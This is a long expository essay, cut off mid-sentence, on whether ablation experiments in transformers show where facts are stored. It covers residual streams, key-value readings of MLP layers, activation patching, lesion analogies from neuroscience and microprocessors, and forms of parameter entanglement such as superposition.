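# Parameter entanglement in transformers and the limits of ablation as evidence for where facts are stored

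## How a transformer recalls a fact, and how a part of it is removed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". It computes this prediction using only the prompt and its parameters (or weights), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output from its internal computation, have therefore asked where among the parameters a given fact is stored. One common method is ablation, which means removing or disturbing a part of the network and checking whether the model still gives the answer. If the model no longer predicts "Paris", this suggests but does not prove that the part stored the fact.

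The parameters of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, are entangled to some degree, so one often cannot say what a given parameter does without saying what others do. If the model stops giving the right answer when a part is removed, that part may have held the fact, or other parts may have needed its output. The lost answer is therefore weaker evidence of where the fact was stored than it seems. To judge this evidence, one needs to know how the model gets from the prompt to the answer and exactly what the experimenter removes.

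### From prompt to probability

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, units of text that are often smaller than words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 and far longer in large models.

From here on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back to the stream.

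A layer has two parts. The first consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms it linearly and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The second part, the MLP layer, processes each position separately, so only attention heads can move information from one position to another.

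This matters for the Eiffel Tower. The model reads its next word off the stream at the last token, "of", whose embedding contains nothing about towers or France. Some head has to bring information from the earlier tokens to that position. (In the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed, early MLP layers first enrich the vector at the subject's last token, and later heads extract the attribute from it.)

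After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $\pi$ into probabilities:

$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^{\pi_{\text{Paris}}}}{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities of the possible answers. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit for "Rome", "Paris" is about twenty times as probable, and adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before they measure a component's effect on the answer.

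### The layer update as a sum

Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ for the output of its MLP. Then

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}.$$

The MLP's input differs between models. In GPT-2 it is $x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell}$, which includes the output of the same layer's attention heads. In GPT-J, the other model that Geva and colleagues study, attention and the MLP run in parallel on $x^{\ell-1}$, so removing a layer's attention output does not affect that layer's MLP at the same position.

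Applying the update again and again gives the final vector as one long sum, the embedding plus everything that every layer added:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\right)$$

The GPT-2 version with 1.5 billion parameters has 48 layers, so its final vector at "of" is the sum of 97 vectors. One can go finer, since an attention output is itself a sum over heads and an MLP output a sum over neurons. The logit inherits this structure. Let $w$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for "Paris" (with the fixed gains of the final normalization folded in) and $\sigma$ the factor by which the model rescales the final vector:

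$$\pi_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(x^{0}\cdot w + \sum_{\ell}\left(a^{\ell}\cdot w + m^{\ell}\cdot w\right)\right)$$

McGrath and colleagues point out that the logit is linear in the layer outputs if $\sigma$ is held fixed at its value from the actual run. Each component then contributes a definite share of the logit. If the logit for "Paris" is 14 and a single MLP layer contributes 5 of it, it is natural to say that this layer supplied the answer, or a good part of it. The question of how much each layer supplied would not arise in this form if each layer overwrote the previous layer's output instead of adding to a running sum.

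The shares can be positive or negative, however, and they largely cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured them in eighteen models and found that the contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution for it. The terms also depend on each other. The output of the thirtieth MLP is a function of the vector it receives, which already contains everything the first twenty-nine layers added. The formula credits each contribution to the component that wrote it to the stream, regardless of that component's input. The value of $\sigma$ depends on all the terms at once, so removing one rescales the rest.

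### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that facts sit in the MLP layers in particular has a traceable source. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that these layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters while most research had gone into attention. They proposed to read the layer as a kind of memory. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer of the classic design computes

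$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the layer's two weight matrices and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. The sum runs over the layer's neurons, and each neuron owns one row of each matrix.

The row $k_i$ is the neuron's *key*, a vector to compare with the input. The row $v_i$ is its *value*, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The number $f(x\cdot k_i)$ says how well the input fits the key, and so how much of the value to add; Geva and colleagues call it the memory coefficient, and "match" is a shorter word for it. (Attention heads also have "keys" and "values". Those are different objects, which the head computes afresh from each prompt.)

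Suppose a neuron has a key pointing in the direction that the stream takes after "Eiffel Tower", and a value that raises the logit of "Paris". If the dot product is 3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the neuron adds three times its value. If the dot product is −1 on a prompt about the Colosseum, $f$ turns it into zero and the neuron adds nothing. In the simplest case, an MLP layer would store the fact as such a key and value pair. Unlike a lookup table, the layer compares the input with all its keys at once and returns a blend of values. Earlier "neural memories" did this too, but they used a softmax over the keys, so a better match for one key reduced the weights of the others, which does not happen in the MLP layer.

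*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the analogy back to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and a 2019 paper moved the MLP's parameters into the attention layers as permanent memory cells. Geva and colleagues added to this work by examining what the keys matched. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to find what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and in the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

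They read each value by multiplying it by the output embedding, which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the value promotes each token. They then checked whether the top token was the word that came next in the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never matched up to layer 10. In higher layers the agreement rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but thousands of times the rate of random guessing.

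These memories only link word sequences and topics to a tendency towards some next word. The study did not look for single facts like the location of a tower. It also found that a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and that in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value in it. Later work made the stronger claim that MLP layers are key-value memories that store factual knowledge. By 2023 Geva and colleagues could cite two papers for this view, and its terms are still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the "knowledge retrieval module" one interpretation of the layer, which seems right. The algebra cannot settle whether the layer stores facts, because any two-layer network of this shape is a sum of matched values, including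 one trained to steer a car.

Many recent models also depart from the classic formula by using gated MLP layers, in which each neuron compares the input with two vectors and multiplies the results (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its value. A list of the tokens that the value promotes therefore doesn't show what the neuron does without the sign of the product.

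### Removing a part, or replacing what it computed

Ablation replaces a component's output or weights with something uninformative to see what the model can no longer do. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated prompt, and this choice can change the result. Geva and colleagues, for example, set the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject to zero in ten consecutive layers.

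Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run that the experimenter has chosen for comparison. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer: "Paris") and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. See whether the output moves towards "Paris".

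The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of overwriting activations from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing them with activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so an effect points to components that deal with the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would single out components that track the language. Plain ablation removes all of this information together, so if the model then answers wrongly, it may have lost the landmark, the language, or the information that the sentence is about a place.

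Researchers can patch activations from an intact run into a disturbed one and see which restore the answer, or patch disturbed activations into an intact run and see which break it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the first as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour and the second as a test of whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

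All these interventions change activations, the temporary numbers of a single run, and leave the weights intact, so the model works as before on the next prompt. Removing weights is a lasting change that affects every position of every later prompt; Zhang and colleagues call pruning a "permanent ablation". Setting a neuron's match to zero at all positions in all runs has exactly the same effect as deleting its value vector, but the two kinds of intervention often differ. Deleting the matrix through which an attention head writes its output stops the head from contributing anything. Deleting the matrix that forms its queries, in a model without bias terms, makes all its attention scores equal, so the head still produces output, now using a plain average over the positions available to it.

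A stored fact, if there is such a thing, is a property of the weights. Activations also depend on the prompt, so an experiment that changes an activation may not show which weights store the fact. Suppose that replacing the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 20 changes the model's output from "Rome" to "Paris". The weights that connect the tower with the city could be in any of the first twenty layers, or in the embedding.

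### Direct and total effect

Ablating a component can change the answer by two routes. The component's output goes down the residual stream to the unembedding, and later components also take that output as part of their input. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when one alters the component and lets everything after it respond. The *direct effect* is the change when one alters the component but holds all the others at their values from the intact run. The *indirect effect* is the part that goes through later components. *Successor Heads* (2023) explains that one gets the direct effect of a head by letting the run finish normally and replacing the head's output only at the very end. To get the total effect, one replaces the output during the run.

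Suppose a component A adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and there is a single later component B. Removing A always has a direct effect of −4, but the total effect depends on what B does.

| Output of B | Logit before | Logit after removing A | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, with or without A | 7 | 3 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 with A, 0 without | 7 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −7 |
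| 0 with A, 3 without | 4 | 3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| −4 with A, 0 without | 0 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

The last two rows follow a toy model by McGrath and colleagues. They call the third pattern self-repair, though in their version B compensates for the whole loss, and they call the fourth erasure. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) also notes that an indirect effect could in theory cancel a direct one or reverse its sign. In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the sketch leaves out the rescaling by $\sigma$. In a real model, they add up only approximately.

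A popular technique multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that this captures only the component's direct effect, which seriously limits its use for studying facts. The model predicts "Paris" from the stream at "of", but an MLP layer at "Tower" writes to a different stream. That MLP layer therefore has no direct effect on the answer, whatever it computes, and can influence it only through an attention head in a later layer.

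## The argument from a failed recall to a place of storage

Suppose an experimenter ablates one MLP layer at the token "Tower" and the model stops predicting "Paris". This result does not by itself show that the layer stored the tower's location, though researchers often reason this way. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), for example, says that causal tracing "identifies where information is stored". This method corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores single internal states. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the search for such components a standard first step before editing a model's knowledge or steering its behaviour. It also warns that intervening on a component can change the output a great deal even if that component does only a small part of the computation.

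### The premises

Let F be a fact and C a component. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Removing C harms the recall of F more than it harms controls.
2. The harm comes from losing what C did, and not from whatever the experimenter put in its place.
3. C supplied the fact. It did not merely route it, format it or enable other components to produce it.
4. C does not share the credit with other components.

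Therefore, C stores F.

An ablation experiment directly measures only the difference between F and the controls. The other premises are about why the ablation does harm, and they need further experiments or assumptions to support them.

The controls are things the model should still be able to do. If it loses "Paris" but also loses "Rome" and its grammar, the experimenter has broken the model and learned little about where it stores the tower's city. Suppose C is a neuron that helps the model recognize the Eiffel Tower. Without it, the model can no longer give the tower's city, height or engineer. If the controls are the cities of other landmarks, C will look specific to F. Only other questions about the same tower would show that the model has lost access to the tower and not just its city. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons of this kind by varying the attribute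 in the prompt while keeping the entity fixed, and then tests whether they act as reusable access points to facts about that entity.

One also has to define F. A model can express the same fact in many ways, and an experiment on one prompt is evidence about that prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a prompt about the most iconic structure. Rewording the prompt also moved the result for the Space Needle from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few examples, not a systematic count, but a fact stored in a single layer should not move when someone rewords the question.

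*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests the related assumption that a model stores a fact independently of the format of the task. If it does, no parameters should be specific to one fact in one format. But for each pair of a fact and a task, the study identifies a sparse set of parameters whose removal harms performance on that pair and has little effect on other facts in the same task. This selective loss could mean either that the model stores the fact several times, once for each format, or that the parameters only give one format access to a shared store.

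The premise about the replacement can fail even if the controls are good. C might write nearly the same vector on every prompt, and the later layers that handle landmarks might depend on that vector. Setting C's output to zero would then harm recall of landmarks, even though C never computed anything about any of them. Replacing the output with its average would do almost no harm.

The premise that C supplied the fact may be false, because C could have had at least three other roles. An attention head may *route* the city from "Tower" to "of", where the model predicts the next word. Another component may *format* the answer by signalling that a city comes next, so that without it the model outputs "France". A third may *enable* the recall, for instance by keeping the residual stream at a size that later layers can handle. In each case, removing C can stop the model from outputting "Paris"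 even though C's weights do not link the tower to the city.

A numerical example illustrates the premise about credit. Suppose the logit of "Paris" rises by 6 if components A and B are both present, and by 0 if either is missing. Removing either component then lowers the logit by 6. Applying the argument to each in turn places the whole fact in A and then the whole fact in B, and the two losses add up to 12, although A and B together raised the logit by only 6.

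Researchers also infer that C does not store F when removing C leaves recall of F intact. This inference is no safer than the one from a failed recall, because it is valid only if no other component compensated for the removal. In the earlier toy model of self-repair, for example, a later component made up for most of the loss.

### Three meanings of "localized"

Even with all premises in place, "C stores F" could mean several things. A survey of 96 papers, posted as a preprint in August 2026, suggests that part of the disagreement over whether knowledge is localized comes from running three properties together:

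- *Representational* localization means that one can reliably read information about the fact from a restricted set of units, using a specified method of reading.
- *Causal* localization means that intervening on a restricted set of units changes the model's behaviour with respect to the fact in a specific way.
- *Editable* localization means that one can change the fact by updating a restricted region of the model's own weights, while unrelated facts stay as they were.

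Ablation is evidence for causal localization, but people who say that a layer "stores" a fact usually seem to mean more than that. They also expect to find the fact by inspecting the layer and to change it by changing the layer. A layer can have one of these properties without the others. A classifier trained on the activations of layer 5 may recover the city even though no later layer uses that information. In one case the survey discusses, Sharma and Le found demographic information strongly represented in early layers, while its measurable influence on behaviour occurred mostly in later ones. Editing can also succeed in layers other than the ones tracing identifies.

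A claim that a fact is stored in a restricted part of a model also needs to specify the size of that part, such as one layer out of 48 or ten neurons out of 4,096. Without a limit on size, the claim is trivial, because every fact that a model knows is localized to the whole model. Sizes in different units are hard to compare, since a single MLP layer may hold millions of weights and a set of 100 neurons may be spread over every layer.

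The survey says that nobody has yet rigorously measured all three properties together, and that most direct comparisons so far concern causal and editable localization. It does not claim that the properties are independent. For now, it seems best to treat a result about one of them as a hypothesis about the other two.

### Necessary, sufficient and portable

Causal localization covers more than one relation. C is *necessary* for F if the model fails to recall F without C. It is *sufficient* if restoring C's output in a disturbed run brings the answer back. Both depend on the rest of the network, which turns C's output into a word. A stricter condition is that C is *portable*, meaning that copying its weights into another network that did not know F would make that network know it.

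The following components are invented, but they show how these properties separate.

| Component | Necessary | Sufficient | Portable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only neuron that matches "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Paris" | yes | yes | yes |
| One of two such neurons, either of which is enough | no | yes | yes |
| The only head that moves "Paris" from "Tower" to "of" | yes | yes | no |
| A component that keeps the stream at a workable size | yes | no | no |

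The head is a problem for this argument because it passes both of the usual tests without storing the fact. Removing it loses the answer, and restoring its output recovers the answer. But the head only moves a city that came from elsewhere in the network, and it would have moved "Rome" just as readily. If it were copied into a network that had not been trained on text about the Eiffel Tower, it would have no city to move. It looks sufficient because the experimenter restored its *output*, which on this prompt already contained the city.

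Even a real key-value neuron can't simply be copied from one network into another. Its key is a direction in the residual stream, and two networks trained from different random starting points need not use the same direction for the Eiffel Tower, so the copied neuron would probably match nothing. The neuron therefore contains the fact only relative to a code that the rest of its network shares. A fairer test would put the neuron into a copy of the same network from before it learned the fact, because most of the directions would still agree.

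### A radio and a microprocessor

Nobody knows in advance where a language model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell how often the argument misleads. One can instead test it on machines that people built and understand. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a recording from 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory gives the example of a radio that may start to howl when you take out a part. This does not mean that the part was a howl suppressor, because removing it leaves a different system, in which the other parts work under changed conditions. Gregory directed this at neurologists who inferred the function of a brain area from the symptoms that followed its removal, and he recalled making the point in his first paper, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence.

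The same caution applies to a model that outputs "Rome" after an ablation. The missing component need not have stored "Paris" or suppressed "Rome". The remaining components produce the wrong answer together. Gregory accepted that a coarse map of the brain, with vision and memory in different places, was broadly correct, but he objected to deducing what each part does from what happens when it is gone.

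Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out the experiment on a larger scale. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and (in a nearly identical version) of the Atari game console. Another team had reconstructed the chip's 3,510 transistors and every connection between them from microscope images. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They disturbed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still ran far enough to draw its first frame.

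| Games that no longer reached the first frame | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

About 5 percent of the transistors were necessary for exactly one game. By the argument's logic, some of them would be *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. A transistor that matters for only one of these three games may well matter for games outside this set. Presumably the one game uses some operation during its start-up that the other two do not.

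The 186 transistors satisfy the premise about controls very well, since two other games still start. They clearly fail the premise about supply, because the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are stored in a separate memory, from which the processor reads them one by one. Inferring a place of storage from this experiment would therefore wrongly locate the game in the processor.

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high rather than removing the transistor, so it stayed switched on. A transistor stuck on can send a wrong signal to its neighbours, so some of the 1,946 harmful cases may reflect that signal rather than the loss of a function. The 1,565 harmless cases are also ambiguous, because a transistor may serve an operation that none of the games needs before its first frame, and the test would then miss its function.

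The processor was designed, and almost half of its parts were indispensable, whereas a transformer learns its weights and sums the outputs of many components. The counts from the processor therefore cannot be used to estimate how often ablation misleads in a language model. They do show that removing a component can cause a highly selective loss even when the component has no specific connection to what was lost. Jonas and Kording add that lesions would be more informative if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation, because a failure would then point to that operation. The closest equivalent for a language model would be pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

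### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long known that a patient losing one ability while keeping another is weak evidence that the brain has separate modules for the two. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. This does not show that walking doesn't use the knee, because running may simply demand more of it. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses task 1 and keeps task 2 while another shows the reverse. Neither task can then be the harder one for both patients, so it is natural to infer separate modules.

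For example, Bullinaria (2005) reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the patient CAV could read 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones, while the patient PW could read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, obtained this pattern from a neural network that had no module for either kind of word. The network learned to pronounce 40 words through their meanings. A word's spelling activated a hidden layer, which activated a set of 98 semantic features, such as "soft" or "found in kitchens", and these led to the pronunciation. A loop of "clean-up" units fed back into the semantic features and pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Concrete words had more features than abstract words.

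Removing connections between the spelling units and the hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. McClelland and Lupyan explain why in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. A concrete word has many features, so it can make good use of the feedback loop and tolerate a poor signal from the spelling. An abstract word has fewer features and depends more on the forward connections. Both kinds of word use both pathways, but to different degrees.

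Random damage to either pathway could produce either pattern of deficit. Plaut also concluded that single cases are risky evidence, because equally large lesions varied so much in their effects. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random, which gave them 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the semantic features caused deficits only for concrete words, so the network had developed a partial division of labour that nobody built into it.

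Chance can account for some of these cases. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the expected tails of a bell curve. Someone who ablates thousands of neurons and reports the one with the most selective effect on "Paris" is also picking from the tail. The effect may be real on the prompts used to find it, but they would need new prompts to know whether it concerns the fact.

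McClelland and Lupyan add an example in which both deficits arise within one small network that learns English past tenses. When they removed 80 percent of the connections before training, the network got 75 percent of regular verbs and 22 percent of exceptions right. When they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending in 60 percent of cases during training, it got 38 percent of regular verbs and 97 percent of exceptions right. These deficits arose during development, not from lesions to a trained network, but it would still be wrong to infer separate modules from them.

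### What defenders of lesion studies reply

Bullinaria argues that the dispute with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". The lesions correctly showed that the two damaged sites contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. That seems right, and it suggests a more modest use of ablation. Plaut's lesions showed which connections matter more for abstract words, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network stores abstract words in those connections.

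His other reply is that many double dissociations in networks are artefacts of small size. In a network with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the sum of all contributions, because others partly cancelled them. Removing one could therefore swing the output in any direction, so individual units behaved like small modules. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large, and in sufficiently large, distributed networks the double dissociations disappeared. Only a single dissociation remained, in which regular items survived more damage than irregular items of the same frequency.

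Language models are vastly larger, which should help if it makes each contribution small compared with the total. But Oskin measured large contributions that mostly cancel, which suggests that one should check this condition rather than assume it.

Tim Shallice defended the study of damage, although his 1988 book on the method had listed non-modular systems that can produce dissociations. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) considered the worry that damaged behaviour might reveal little about networks with blurred boundaries, but believed it would remain informative. They discussed two models of spelling whose internal boundaries are blurred in this way. By contrast, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports systematic lesions of a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules even when it has them. The cognitive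 scientist Nick Chater concludes that no abstract principle is enough to link deficits to structures, and that each link has to be judged on its merits, together with other evidence.

One can make this precise by asking how much better storage explains the result than a rival explanation does. Let E be the result of the ablation. For the rival that C merely routes the fact, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{stores}\mid E)}{P(\text{routes}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid\text{stores})}{P(E\mid\text{routes})}\times\frac{P(\text{stores})}{P(\text{routes})}.$$

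If the model would lose "Paris" with probability 0.9 whether C stores the city or only routes it, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the ablation gives no reason to prefer storage, however dramatic the loss. But if the model still knows the cities of fifty other landmarks, routing becomes less likely, because ablating a head that routes cities in general would rarely leave all of those intact. If the combined result has probability 0.6 under storage and 0.03 under routing, the odds shift towards storage by a factor of 20. (The numbers are made up.) The fifty landmarks are no evidence against C being a neuron that recognizes the Eiffel Tower, since ablating that neuron would leave their cities intact too. To test for that, one has to ask the model how tall the tower is.

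## What it means for parameters to be entangled

Asking a model how tall the tower is can only separate the city from the tower if the two don't depend on the same parameters. They may well do so if the parameters are entangled, a word that covers at least four situations:

- *Superposition*: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several features.
- *Shared weights*: a single number in a weight matrix contributes to several facts.
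- *Joint computation*: several components produce a fact together, and none of them produces it alone.
- *Private code*: a component writes its output in a form that only the rest of its own network can use.

A network can have all four at once. Distinguishing them is useful because they mislead experimenters in different ways and need different checks.

### Features that share neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red in an image or a particular landmark in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. If the feature is present with strength $x$, the activation contains $x$ times that direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many *almost* perpendicular ones. Two features whose directions are not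 quite perpendicular interfere, because when one is present, the other appears weakly present too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

To see whether networks exploit this, they trained small ones to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions.

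Three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions are simple enough to work through by hand. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second neurons. The dot product of any two different directions is −1/2. If only feature 1 is present, the scores for the three features are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each comes out at half its strength. The network therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

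Setting the first neuron to zero removes feature 1 entirely, since its direction had no other component. Features 2 and 3 each lose the quarter of their squared length that was in that neuron, so each now scores three quarters when it occurs alone. An experimenter would see one feature lost and two slightly weakened, and might well conclude that the first neuron stores feature 1, even though it also held part of the other two.

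The triangle could just as well have had a different orientation, because the network's output depends on $W$ only through $W^{\top}W$, and rotating the whole triangle does not change $W^{\top}W$. The last row of the table shows the effect of the same ablation after a 30-degree rotation.

| Squared length left | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First neuron set to zero | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
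| Second neuron set to zero | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Triangle rotated by 30°, first neuron set to zero | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the rotated network, removing the first neuron leaves feature 3 unchanged but makes features 1 and 2 impossible to tell apart, because both now point in the same direction. The two networks compute the same function before the ablation, yet the ablation suggests that they store the same features in different places.

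An MLP layer is less arbitrary than this. Its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are special directions and there is some reason to expect training to align features with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and note that it only encourages alignment. The need to fit in more features works against it. They also say it is very unclear how much of the toy-model results carries over to real networks.

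One of those results would affect the choice of controls if it carried over. Features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. Because a single token rarely refers to both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, other landmarks may then be especially likely to share neurons with the tower, and they are the obvious controls for a fact about it.

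### Shared weights and joint computation

Superposition concerns activations, but the same crowding can occur in the weights. Suppose a matrix has to produce "Paris" from the key $(1, 0)$, which stands for the Eiffel Tower, and "Rome" from the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which stands for the Colosseum. The simplest way to store both is to add up one term for each fact:

$$M = v_{\text{Paris}}\,(1,\ 0) + v_{\text{Rome}}\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

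The first column of $M$ is then $v_{\text{Paris}} + 0.6\,v_{\text{Rome}}$, and the second is $0.8\,v_{\text{Rome}}$. The matrix returns one unit of "Paris" and 0.6 of "Rome" for the tower's key, and 0.6 of "Paris" and one unit of "Rome" for the Colosseum's, so both answers are correct but a little noisy.

Deleting the first column makes the tower's key return nothing, while the Colosseum's key still returns "Rome" at 0.64 units. Deleting the second column leaves the tower's key working as before, but the Colosseum's key now returns 0.6 units of "Paris" and only 0.36 of "Rome". Although this is a double dissociation, the first column does not store only the tower's city, because every number in it is a sum of contributions from both facts.

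The overlap between the keys causes the noise but not the sharing. If the two keys were perpendicular, the answers would be clean, but the facts would still share weights unless each key lined up with a single column. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss this sort of crowding as "weight superposition". They consider the resulting interference a central obstacle to moving from explaining what a model does on one example to describing the model as a whole.

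In joint computation, by contrast, several components share one fact. The clearest example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, and knowing all the bits but one gives no information about the answer. If a separate component handled each bit, removing any one component would reduce the network to guessing, even though no single component contains the answer. Detecting joint computation requires removing components together as well as one at a time.

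### The private code between two matrices

Suppose one matrix writes a vector and a second matrix turns that vector into an output, with nothing in between. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 R^{-1})(R\,W_1).$$

The pair on the right computes the same function as the pair on the left. The first matrix now encodes its output differently, and the second reverses that change.

For example, let $W_1$ map the Eiffel Tower to the code $(1, 0)$ and the Colosseum to $(0, 1)$, and let $W_2$ map these codes to "Paris" and "Rome". If $R$ swaps the two coordinates, the new first matrix maps the tower to $(0, 1)$, and the new second matrix maps $(0, 1)$ to "Paris". The old and new networks both give the right answer for both landmarks. But combining the new first matrix with the old second matrix gives "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Neither matrix contains the fact on its own, because the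 effect of each depends on the other.

This happens in every attention head. A head applies a value matrix to the vectors it attends to and an output matrix to the result, with only a weighted average in between. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's behavior determines only the product of the two matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a free matrix of this kind between each head's value and output matrices, another between its query and key matrices, and the freedom to reorder the heads. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that the heads in each group then share only two free matrices, and that these generate all the equivalent sets of weights if the weight matrices have full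 rank.

Other parts of the transformer allow less freedom:

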